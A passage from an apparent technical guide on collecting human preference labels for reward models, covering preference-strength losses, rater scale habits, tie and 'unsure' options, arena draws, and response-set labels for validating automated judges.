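- weighted: −m × ln σ(g)

Suppose raters found a response much better, so m is 3, but the model gives it a lead of only 1. The plain loss doesn't account for the strength of the preference. σ(1) is 0.73, so the loss is 0.31. The margin loss subtracts m from the lead, so a lead of 1 is two points short. σ(−2) is 0.12, and the loss rises to 2.13. The weighted loss is three times the plain loss, or 0.94, as though the pair appeared three times in the data.

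| Model's lead (g) | Strength (m) | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.127 | 0.020 |

Once the preferred response scores 5 points higher than the other, the plain and weighted losses are close to zero. The margin loss for a "much better" pair is still 0.127, so training continues to widen the gap. Meta introduced the margin version for *Llama 2*, with larger margins for stronger preferences. The HelpSteer2 team proposed the weighted version, which uses the strength of the preference without requiring any particular gap between the scores.

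The choice of loss can also change which response scores higher. Suppose 60 raters find A slightly better, 40 find B much better, and the developer trains on every vote. With the plain loss, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41 in favour of A. With the weighted loss, the 40 votes for B count as 120, and the gap becomes 0.69 in favour of B. With the margin loss, the gap is about 0.40 in favour of A.

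Letting the 40 win makes sense if they noticed a dangerous error that the others missed, but not if they simply tend to click "much better". Averaging the scores before training, as NVIDIA does, has a similar effect, because the average of all 100 votes would be 0.6 points toward B.

### What strength adds to training

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses by training Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each one on the same HelpSteer2 data. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 items, each with one response marked as better. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. When the team started from a model already trained on separate helpfulness scores, the plain, margin and weighted losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. After one more adjustment, the weighted version reached 94.1 and ranked first among more than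 140 reward models in October 2024.

Gains and losses in different categories partly cancel out in the averages. In training from scratch, weighting raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3 to 83.5 but lowered it on mathematics and coding from 97.9 to 96.0. Margins raised accuracy by 4.1 points on safety but lowered it by 3.1 on mathematics and coding.

The team also used each loss to train a chatbot directly, without a reward model. The three chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, an automated test of chatbot responses. The uncertainty was nearly three points either way, so accounting for the strength of preferences made no detectable difference on this test.

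These results are now mostly of historical interest. In their 2025 HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues described RewardBench as no longer relevant for the best reward models. Some of those models scored above 95%, and the test contained clues to the correct answers. In the mathematics items, for instance, the correct answer appeared in a box and the wrong one after the words "# Answer". They still chose the weighted loss for their new reward models, citing the 2024 comparison.

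Khorasani and colleagues (2026) returned to margins and combined them with the noise estimates described earlier. They also tested simpler versions of their method, which give some idea of how much the strength labels contributed. The following results are for an 8-billion-parameter model on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, where a tie counts as half a win:

| Training method | Wins against ordinary direct preference optimization |
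|---|---|
| Strength margins only | 54.75% |
| Strength margins and length correction | 56.56% |
| Strength margins, length correction and estimated noise | 65.31% |
| SimPO (length correction, no strength labels) | 58.94% |

Margins alone gave a small advantage, with a 95% confidence interval for the win rate of 51.4% to 58.2%. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they gave no detectable advantage (50.62%). Adding the noise estimates produced the largest improvement. SimPO, an existing method that ignores strength labels, did better than margins alone, so strength labels appear useful mainly in combination with other information. The evidence is thin, though, because all the models came from a single random seed and a reward model decided the winners.

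The question of strength versus confidence also arises in how to combine a margin m with a prompt's noise level q. Khorasani and colleagues tried both subtracting the margin first, (g − m)/q, and dividing first, g/q − m. Take the earlier pair, with g at 1 and m at 3, and suppose its prompt is twice as noisy as usual, so q is 2. Subtracting first gives −1 and a loss of 1.31, less than the 2.13 for a prompt of normal noise. Dividing first gives −2.5 and a loss of 2.58, more than 2.13.

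The right order depends on what raters mean by "much better". If they mean a large difference in quality, the margin is in the same units as the scores, and subtracting first makes sense. If they mean a difference that is large compared with the noise, the label is closer to a statement of confidence, and dividing first makes sense. The results don't show which order is better. In the 1-billion-parameter model, subtracting first scored slightly higher on 400 prompts (58.75% to 58.25%) and slightly lower on 800 (55.88% to 56.94%).

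### Do strong preferences hold up better?

If strength labels are informative, a rater should usually prefer a response that other raters found much better. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, using the individual votes that NVIDIA had released. They hid one vote at a time and checked whether it favored the same response as the remaining votes. They counted a hidden vote only if the remaining raters agreed on which response was better, and grouped the hidden votes by the average strength of those raters' preferences.

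| Average strength of the remaining votes | Hidden votes | Hidden rater preferred the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Human raters are unlikely to have cast 3,929 votes without a single exception, especially when the raw kappa for HelpSteer2 was only 0.489, so this apparently strong support for strength labels is doubtful.

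NVIDIA had probably already removed the exceptions. Three to five people judged each pair, but NVIDIA released votes from "up to 3 annotators", apparently the votes left after the filtering described earlier.

The numbers in the audit fit this exactly. With three votes per pair, a unanimous pair provides three hidden votes that count. A pair split two to one provides only one, because hiding either majority vote leaves two votes that differ. In total, 118 hidden votes differed from the other two, so 118 pairs were split. The other 2,349 of the 2,467 eligible pairs were unanimous, which gives 118 + 3 × 2,349 = 7,165 hidden votes, the total that Khorasani and colleagues report.

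Such a filter guarantees the two scores of 100%. If two votes for the same response average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. A vote for the other response is −1 or lower, so it is at least three points away from that vote. This exceeds the two-point limit, so NVIDIA would have excluded the pair.

The table is little evidence about strength, because the rise in agreement from weak to strong preferences, the point of the audit, would appear even if strength meant nothing. If three raters ignored the responses and each rolled a die to pick one of the six buttons, and NVIDIA then applied its filter, the two stronger groups would still show 100% agreement. In the weakest group, the remaining votes would be either 1 and 1, which allows a hidden vote of −1, 1, 2 or 3, or 1 and 2 in either order, which allows 1, 2 or 3. Only one of these ten equally likely combinations is a disagreement,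 so agreement would be 90%. Real raters did better in that group, with 96.35%.

Khorasani and colleagues note that the 100% figures apply only where the remaining raters agreed, and that the audit doesn't show whether the steps on the scale are equally large. The audit also doesn't show calibration, so readers can't infer how likely a "much better" judgment is to be right. It can't distinguish a large difference in quality from low noise either. A more informative audit would need the original three to five votes for every pair, including those NVIDIA dropped.

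*Llama 2* provides better evidence. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured how often its reward models gave the higher score to the response the rater had chosen.

| Rater's answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

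The reward models predicted strong preferences far more accurately than weak ones, and Meta reports that raters also agreed with one another more often on strong ones. At the lowest level, labeled "negligibly better / unsure", the models did barely better than chance. Either raters were guessing, or they saw differences too subtle for the models to learn, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

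The same figures can be used to roughly check the assumption that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better". If each accuracy is converted to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the number of correct predictions per wrong one), the top three levels for helpfulness are in a ratio of about 1 to 1.6 to 3.2, reasonably close to 1 to 2 to 3. For safety, the ratio is about 1 to 1.8 to 4.3, so the step up to "significantly better" is much larger. This measure is crude because accuracy depends on the reward model as well as on the raters. Still, a developer who uses the same three numbers for every kind of task is probably getting some of them wrong.

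### Raters who use the scale differently

People also differ in how readily they choose the strong options. WorldJen provides an unusually clear example because three of its seven raters each judged all 750 pairs of video clips. One of the three, an outside rater with a background in mathematics, answered "much better" for 5.2% of the pairs, while another, a co-author of the paper, did so for 56.5%. A rater with a background in visual art had the highest share, 62.6%, but judged only 147 pairs, which may have been easier.

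Inbasekar and colleagues report that the mathematician preferred the same clip as one of the other raters 76.0% of the time, compared with an average of 66.9% between raters, so this rater wasn't an outlier in choosing the better clip. The co-author judged all the pairs a second time under another account and chose the same clip 89.7% of the time. Both raters had fairly clear preferences but used different words to describe how strong they were. The earlier example of app screens, where one participant almost never answered "much better" and another gave that answer for over 90% of pairs, suggests that such differences are common.

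A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two raters compare the same pair, and their impressions of A's lead vary around a true value of 1, with the random variation that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Both choose A whenever their impression is above 0, which happens 73% of the time. One answers "much better" when the impression is above 2, and the other only when it is above 4. The first will then answer "A is much better" 27% of the time and the second 5%, although their impressions follow the same distribution. Khorasani and colleagues describe a full statistical model with cut-offs of this kind between the answers. They warn that if the cut-offs can vary freely from prompt to prompt, the differences in noise that the developer wanted to measure can appear as differences in the cut-offs instead.

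Raters' individual habits matter once preference strength affects training. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the mathematician's average vote in WorldJen counts 1.72 and the co-author's 2.39. Choosing "much better" more often therefore gives the co-author 39% more influence over the same 750 pairs. Inbasekar and colleagues avoid this problem in their main ranking by using only the winner of each comparison, but they use the weights when fitting a secondary score to human preferences.

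Groups of raters can also differ. In HelpSteer3, raters from the company Scale AI handled the general, scientific and coding prompts, and their overall scores peaked near "better" on both sides. Raters from another company, Translated, handled the non-English prompts, and their scores clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the non-English prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection of conversations, and easier prompts would leave smaller differences between the responses.

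Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, and those scores clustered around 0 too. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, yet their scores peaked on both sides of 0. Scale AI may have changed how it trained raters between the two projects, or coding responses may differ more clearly in quality. The published data don't show which is true, so a developer who combines the subsets can't be sure that a 2 means the same thing in each.

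One possible correction replaces each rater's labels with ranks. The mathematician's "clearly better" covers the 34th to the 95th percentile of their answers, and the co-author's "much better" covers everything above the 43rd or 44th. The labels' midpoints, around the 64th and 72nd percentiles, are close. But the method assumes that both raters perceived equally large differences, and someone who works with video every day may really perceive larger ones. It also requires raters to judge the same pairs, or equally difficult ones, because someone who often answers "much better" may have been given pairs with obvious winners.

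The thresholds in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* avoid the first assumption because they depend on how often a rater's answers match the researchers', not on how often the rater picks each point. A cautious rater gets a lower threshold than a bold one. However, the researchers have to judge some of the same pairs themselves, and their judgment becomes the standard. To compare raters, the OpenAI team also drew 10 to 20% of each person's questions from a shared pool.

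## Ties, "unsure", "neither" and skipping

The scales in the previous section have no button for a rater who finds two poems equally good, or for one who can't follow either of two proofs. Other instruments offer answers outside the scale, such as "tie" or "unsure", and some let raters skip an item. Developers often discard all of these responses, although they mean different things.

### What each answer records

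| Answer | What the rater reports | What a developer learns about the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Compared them, found no difference that matters | Similar quality, both acceptable |
| Equally bad | Compared them, found no difference that matters | Similar quality, both poor |
| Cannot tell, or "unsure" | Tried to compare them and failed | Nothing |
| Neither is valid | Both fail the task | Both are poor, though one may be worse |
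| Skip | No judgment | Nothing, and the reason is unknown |

"Equally good" and "equally bad" are both ties. A rater who picks "neither is valid" is judging each response against a standard, not comparing the two. The HelpSteer2 guidelines, which Wang and colleagues published with their preference data, give the example of a user who asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, so the second response is two hours closer, but a model shouldn't be trained on that difference. The guidelines reserve "neither is valid" for egregious failures. If both responses do what the prompt asked without a critical error, the rater has to choose between them.

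"Unsure" is easily confused with a tie. A rater who can't follow two proofs has no grounds for calling them equal, and one may be worthless. Some instruments offer "maybe" but define it as "both answers are reasonable", which is a definite judgment about the item.

A skip is the hardest answer to interpret because raters skip for different reasons. HelpSteer2's raters could skip tasks they were unable to rate effectively, but a rater can also skip because the text is long or the pay is low. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), crowd workers comparing pictures had a "not sure" button, and the researchers recorded "skipped" if a worker gave no answer within eight seconds. Some of those workers were probably undecided, and others had probably looked away. Raters paid per item have little reason to skip the ones they can't judge unless the developer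 also pays for skipped items.

### One button for several answers

Suppose a form offers only A, B and "tie", and 30 of 100 raters click "tie" for the two proofs. The developer can't tell from that count why they chose it. If they checked both and found them equally sound, the reward model should give the proofs similar scores. If they couldn't follow the mathematics, the developer needs better-qualified raters. If they found a fatal error in each, neither proof should score well.

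Giving raters one button for both "tie" and "both are bad" can hide which of the two is becoming more common. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, has a separate button for each. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of the site's votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed (−0.09). With a single button, an analyst would have seen only that its share rose by 1.62 points a month, and might have concluded that the models were becoming more alike.

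Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the pattern with a threshold. A voter judges the quality of each response and rejects both if neither meets the voter's standard. For example, a voter who rates two responses 5 and 6 picks the better one if their standard is 4, but clicks "both are bad" if it is 7, even though the responses and the gap between them haven't changed. The extra "both are bad" votes did replace votes for a winner, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes stayed flat.

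Voters may have raised their standards or begun to notice more flaws, and the data can't separate the two. The change happened within individuals, since "both are bad" rose by 2.30 points a month when the researchers compared votes from the same network address on the same pair of models. A "both are bad" label from 2023 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from a year later. The researchers removed most of the drift by estimating it from other unchanged pairs judged in the same month, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points to 0.19.

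### The case against a tie button

Wang and colleagues left a tie button out of HelpSteer2 to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make raters look harder at small differences. A rater in a hurry can choose a tie without reading closely, and the choice is rarely flagrantly wrong. They also found that when two responses had received the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden those preferences.

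Chance could account for much of that figure. HelpSteer2 had three to five raters per pair and combined the three closest votes. If raters saw no difference and chose at random between the two "slightly better" buttons, all three would agree in 25% of pairs with three raters. At least three would agree in 62.5% of pairs with four raters, and in every pair with five. Raters following the guidelines would also prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so they would agree even on those pairs.

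The best-known evidence against such options comes from opinion surveys. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether a "no opinion" option filters out people who have no opinion or invites satisficing (giving a just-good-enough answer to save effort). The option appealed most to respondents with the lowest cognitive skills, as measured by education. It also reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. If only people without opinions had chosen it, the remaining answers should have become more reliable.

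Raters may be even more tempted than survey respondents to choose "unsure". Someone asked about the minimum wage often has a view already, but a rater has to read two long responses to form one, and choosing "unsure" lets them skip the reading. Forcing a choice doesn't prevent satisficing, though. A rater who hasn't read the responses can click "response 1 is slightly better" just as quickly, and the developer then receives a label that looks like a real judgment.

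### The case for letting people say they don't know

Krosnick's data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews conducted around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the same question online with 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, offered a "don't know" option to a randomly chosen half, and then asked how sure people were of their answers.

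People with little political knowledge used the "don't know" option most. Respondents who were offered it but still took a side were more confident than those who were not offered it, as one would expect if the least certain people had chosen "don't know". Leaving the option out changed estimated support only on some issues, usually by one to three percentage points, and it mattered most on issues that people knew little about. Later in the survey, the researchers asked about some policies again, giving respondents the other version of the form. One respondent, who had answered "don't know" on the estate tax and then had to pick a side, wrote to them that the new answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid."

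Elkjær and Wlezien expected uninformed people to guess at random, which pulls results toward an even split. If 700 informed people favour a policy by 70% to 30% and 300 uninformed people split evenly, measured support falls to 64%. Raters who can't check a response may do more harm, because they tend to judge it by length, layout or a confident tone. Their guesses favour the more polished response instead of cancelling out.

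*Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"* (Groeneman, 2011) gives a rule of thumb that helps reconcile the two sides. A pollster can leave out "don't know" if nearly everyone surveyed is likely to hold a view already, and should otherwise include it. For raters, the equivalent question is whether nearly everyone can reach a judgment with the time and knowledge they have. Nearly all raters can choose between two short poems, so forcing a choice there does little harm, but many can't judge between two proofs and will guess if the form has no "unsure" option.

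The 2021 image study adopted its "not sure" button partly because earlier tests of image compression had found that such a button reduced raters' stress and fatigue.

### What became of HelpSteer2's undecided pairs

HelpSteer2's raters had no tie button but still produced many undecided pairs. Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of pairs because even the three closest votes were more than two points apart. In their example, the scores were −3, −1, 2 and 3, so two raters favoured each response and the three closest votes spanned four points. The team also excluded the 22% of pairs that averaged to 0 from training. Together the two rules removed about three in ten pairs and left 7,118.

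The pairs that scored 0 were probably not the ties, because a pair scored 0 only when raters preferred different responses. The guidelines told raters to choose the shorter response in a tie, so three raters who found a pair tied and followed this rule would all make the same choice. The pair would score 1 or −1, stay in the data, and train the reward model to slightly prefer shorter responses. Dropping the zeros therefore removed pairs that raters disagreed on and left many of the real ties in place.

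Some raters picked a winner, as they had to, and then wrote in the comment box that the responses were equal. The team later discarded every written justification that didn't say which response was better, including these. Skips and "neither is valid" votes produced no usable vote, though fewer than 10% of pairs ended up with fewer than three usable votes. For those pairs, the vote count doesn't show whether a missing rater lacked knowledge or thought neither response was valid.

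Quadratic-weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes and widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but the example of the die-rolling raters from the previous section suggests otherwise. The raw kappa for those raters would be 0. Of their 216 equally likely combinations of three votes, 60 survive the rule on spread, and 54 of those also survive the removal of zeros. In each of the 54, all three raters prefer the same response, and kappa across them is 0.77.

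Most of the rise thus reflects how strictly the team selected its data. The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that HelpSteer2's raters were certainly not voting at random, as does the fact that 90% of pairs passed the rule on spread, when only 28% would pass with three random votes. The 90% slightly overstates their agreement, because the rule can't reject a pair with five votes. At least three of the five must favour the same response, and votes on the same side are never more than two points apart, so the pair passes even if the other two raters found the opposite response much better. The raw kappa is the better guide to how well two raters will agree on a new pair.

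### What a draw says about two models

Public arenas use votes to rank models, usually with a rating system borrowed from chess. The Elo system treats a draw as evidence of equal ability. A model rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,000, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If the largest possible adjustment is 32 points, a draw moves 32 × (0.76 − 0.5), or about 8 points, from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one.

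Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of arena votes in which 30 to 40% of the battles were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they ignored draws in the updates, their predictions improved, even though they still had to predict draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. This is small in absolute terms, with accuracy rising from 46.3% to 47.3% for Bradley–Terry ratings on battles between models that search the web. But leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come merely from making fewer updates.

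They then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the users' queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings had little effect on draws. Even in the 10% of battles where the ratings differed most, draws were only 4 to 11% less likely than in the rest.

These draws probably include both ties and "both are bad" votes. In the Chatbot Arena log, ties make up 18.7% of votes and "both are bad" 17.0%, for a total of 35.7%, near the middle of the 30 to 40% range. The study also allows for only one kind of draw, although one of its sources, Search Arena, lets users say whether both responses were good or both bad. Two models that fail the same query for different reasons would therefore count as equals.

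A tie can be an accurate judgment of two responses but provide little evidence about how the models compare. If two models both answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the responses are equally good, and a reward model should learn that. But the tie adds almost no information to a leaderboard, because nearly any model would have answered correctly.

Responses that users call tied can still differ in content. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, used GPT-4.1 to list the facts that a good answer in Search Arena should contain, about 12 per query, and scored each response by how many it covered. Among ties, excluding those that users called equally bad, the difference between the two scores was most often near zero. The researchers counted scores within 0.07 of each other, a little less than one fact, as level. They chose this threshold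 because it divided the users' ties most evenly among "A ahead", "B ahead" and "level". So in roughly two thirds of the ties, one response covered about one more fact or several more. Users may have missed the difference, or not cared about it.

### A formula with room for ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability at all. As Agresti (1992) recounts, Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 to allow "no preference". They reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. Write g for the score gap between A and B, as before, and t for the smallest difference a rater notices. Then

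P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − t)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(g + t))

and a tie has whatever probability is left. The formula for A is the one Meta used for its margins, with t in place of the margin, except that here the probability taken from the two wins goes to the tie.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets t to about 1.10 so that equally good responses tie half the time. If A's true lead is 1, raters then prefer A 47.5% of the time, prefer B 10.9% and declare a tie 41.5%.

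Without such a formula, a developer would misestimate the gap in this example, where the true value is 1. If the developer deletes the ties, A wins 81% of the remaining votes, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 1.47. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, A's share is 68% and the estimated gap is 0.77. Davidson's 1970 extension of the model keeps the odds of A winning against B winning the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If Davidson's extension is right, deleting ties wastes data but leaves the estimated gap correct. Votes on a single pair fit both extensions equally well, so a developer needs votes on many pairs to choose between them.

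The same study tried both formulas in training for translation and summarization. Adding pairs of very similar quality to the data for ordinary direct preference optimization, with one response in each pair still marked as the winner, made the models worse. Adding these pairs with either tie formula did not. However, automatic scores, not human raters, had identified the ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human preference data with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

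Human raters have recorded more than 300,000 ties in Chatbot Arena's public log alone, but researchers still discard them. *DIAL* (2026), which corrects automated judges with human votes, started with 7,738 labelled items from Chatbot Arena and excluded 814 ties and 1,494 "both bad" labels, 30% of the total, because its formula requires a winner. Counting ties as half wins led to the same broad conclusions, so the exclusion may not have mattered much in that case.

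Rao and Kupper's threshold suits a rater who has compared two responses and can't see a difference, but not the rater with the two proofs, who would be unsure however much they differed in quality. If a developer records "unsure" as a tie, the formula will treat a valid and an invalid proof as nearly equal. "Both are bad" doesn't fit the formula either, because it depends on how good the responses are and the formula contains only the difference between them.

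### "Yes", "no" or "unsure" for every option

A developer can use "unsure" answers without turning them into ties. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 raters images of single digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each image. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others from a collection in which a program had blended two digits. On average, 14% of the raters who judged an MNIST image used "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for a blended image.

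Because raters answered separately for each digit, they could report which digits they were unsure about. A rater might answer "yes" for 7, "unsure" for 1 and "no" for everything else. The researchers turned such answers into soft labels in two ways. If "unsure" counts as much as "yes", this rater's label is 0.5 for 7 and 0.5 for 1. If it counts half as much, the label is 0.67 for 7 and 0.33 for 1. The researchers averaged these labels over all raters of an image and trained small image-recognition networks on the averages. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the majority answer.

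The following results are for their strongest network, on images where raters disagreed. Accuracy is the share of images on which the network's top answer matched the raters' majority answer. Divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the raters' soft labels, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Training labels | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, blended | Divergence, MNIST | Divergence, blended |
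|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 73.7% | 60.7% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts half | 76.6% | 65.1% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts fully | 77.2% | 65.5% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by three to five points and brought the network's probabilities much closer to the raters', though the gap hardly changed where raters agreed. On MNIST, networks trained on soft labels were less confident about the images that made people unsure. The correlation between the network's confidence and the share of unsure raters was −0.70, compared with −0.47 after training on majority answers.

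The divergence results partly follow from the test setup, since the networks were tested against the same kind of label they were trained on. The accuracy results don't have this problem, but they don't show that the "unsure" button caused the improvement. Every rater had the button, so there is no comparison group without it, and it made almost no difference whether "unsure" counted half or fully. Much of the benefit may come from keeping several people's answers instead of only the majority's.

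Pavlovic and colleagues also say that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage satisficing, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it themselves. They warn against assuming that the results carry over to language, where ambiguity takes other forms. A smudged digit has only ten possible readings and anyone who can read can judge it, but a rater who is unsure about a proof may not know enough to say which answers are possible.

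## Selecting every answer that could be right

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You've set the alarm for the wrong day again, you muppet," and a rater has to say whether the reply is toxic. Like "Cheesehead" in the earlier example, "muppet" can be a friendly joke or an insult, so the rater thinks either answer is reasonable. If the rater clicks "no" on a forced-choice form, the developer never learns that the rater also considered "yes" acceptable.

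Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking instead for the rater's whole response set, meaning every answer that could reasonably apply. This rater would mark both. The researchers designed the method for testing automated judges, but it can work for any question with a short list of answers. It doesn't suit scores from 1 to 100. The final version appeared at NeurIPS as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

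### From response sets to clicks

Suppose 40% of raters accept only "yes, toxic", 30% accept only "no", and 30% accept both. These three shares are the response-set distribution.

A forced-choice form turns each response set into a single click. Guerdan and colleagues describe this step with a translation matrix, which gives the probability of each click for each response set. If raters who accept both answers split evenly, the matrix is

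| Click | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each entry by its group's share and adding up each row gives the forced-choice result. "Yes" gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55% of the clicks, and "no" gets 45%.

The multi-label vector gives the share of raters who accept each answer. Here 70% accept "yes" (40% + 30%) and 60% accept "no" (30% + 30%). The two numbers add up to 130% because raters who accept both count twice.

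The difference can change what a developer does. Suppose a developer blocks a reply if at least 60% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable description. The developer would block the reply based on the response sets (70%) but let it through based on the clicks alone (55%). Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision. A children's app might block a reply if 20% of raters accept "toxic", while a forum for comedians might require 90%.

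### Why the clicks aren't enough

Very different groups of raters can produce the same clicks:

| Raters | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Click Yes | Accept Yes | Accept No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some accept both | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| None accept both | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| Most accept both | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% | 100% | 90% |

Hiring more raters would only measure the 55% more precisely.

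Guerdan and colleagues prove that, if raters make no careless mistakes, a developer can recover the response-set distribution from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified. A task is fully specified when the form has a separate answer for every response set a rater could hold.

A form with only "yes" and "no" fails this condition because it has two answers for three possible sets. In the matrix above, the column for raters who accept both is the average of the other two columns. If ten such raters became firm, five for "yes" and five for "no", the expected clicks would stay the same, so the developer in this example couldn't detect the change from them, even knowing that undecided raters split evenly. Without that knowledge, it could also be that every rater accepts both answers and 55% of them happen to click "yes".

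A "maybe" button can fix this if the instructions require raters to choose it whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, and only then. Each of the three response sets then has its own button, and the developer sees 40%, 30% and 30%. An ordinary "unsure" button isn't enough, because without this rule some raters who accept both answers would still click "yes" or "no", and some who didn't understand the reply would click "unsure".

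Fully specified tasks may also need fewer raters. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges selected using one rating per item on a fully specified task were about as good as judges selected using three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

However, the number of buttons grows quickly with the number of answers. Three answers allow seven response sets, and a five-point scale allows 31. Guerdan and colleagues merged the points of one five-point scale into two answers because they had only eight human ratings per item, far too few to estimate the share of raters who would choose each of the 31 sets. For comparisons between two responses, they suggest a clearly defined tie button. But if "tie" means that either choice would be reasonable, it covers both a rater who finds two poems equally good and a rater torn between a funny one and a moving one.

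### How a worse judge can look better

Developers usually select an automated judge by comparing its answers with the raters' clicks. In the original group, 30% of raters accept both answers. Two hypothetical judges each answer the same question many times. Judge X accepts only "yes" 55% of the time and only "no" 45%. Judge Y's response sets match the raters' (40%, 30% and 30%), but it always answers "yes" when it accepts both and has to choose.

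Judge X matches the raters' clicks perfectly. Judge Y answers "yes" 70% of the time and looks 15 points too strict, even though it and the raters find the same answers reasonable.

To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues add up the squared differences between the multi-label vectors. Judge Y scores 0, a perfect match, and Judge X scores (0.70 − 0.55)² + (0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.045, which reverses the order of the two judges.

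Clicks can still show which judge is better if judges and raters resolve their doubts in the same way. In the simulations, the usual measures of agreement worked about as well as the new one when judges and raters leaned toward the same answer, but did worse when they leaned in opposite directions.

### Where the human response sets came from

The published experiments cover 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Four tasks concern the quality of summaries, and a fifth asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Three ask whether one statement follows from another, and two concern replies in a conversation. The last is about toxic online comments, and for it the researchers chose comments that people had disagreed about. They used 200 items per task and ran each model ten times per item to estimate its forced choices and its response sets.

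Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one example, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth, according to the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

In all 11 tasks, the human ratings came from existing datasets that had recorded only one answer per rater, so the researchers had to reconstruct people's response sets. Only the models marked more than one answer. The separate simulations used computer-generated raters and judges. An experiment on tweets, described later, however, gave people a select-all screen.

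The reconstruction relies on β, the probability that a rater who clicked the negative answer also accepts the positive one. If 55% clicked "toxic", 45% clicked "not toxic" and β is one third, then 0.55 + 0.45 × 1/3, or 70%, accept "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues didn't know β for people, so they tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the models. For the fluency of summaries, the models' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53.

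They are open about this, and trying many values is a sensible way to handle missing data. But the size of the benefit depends on β, which nobody measured in people. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, a developer could do nearly as well by collecting forced choices and comparing their full distribution instead of the majority answer.

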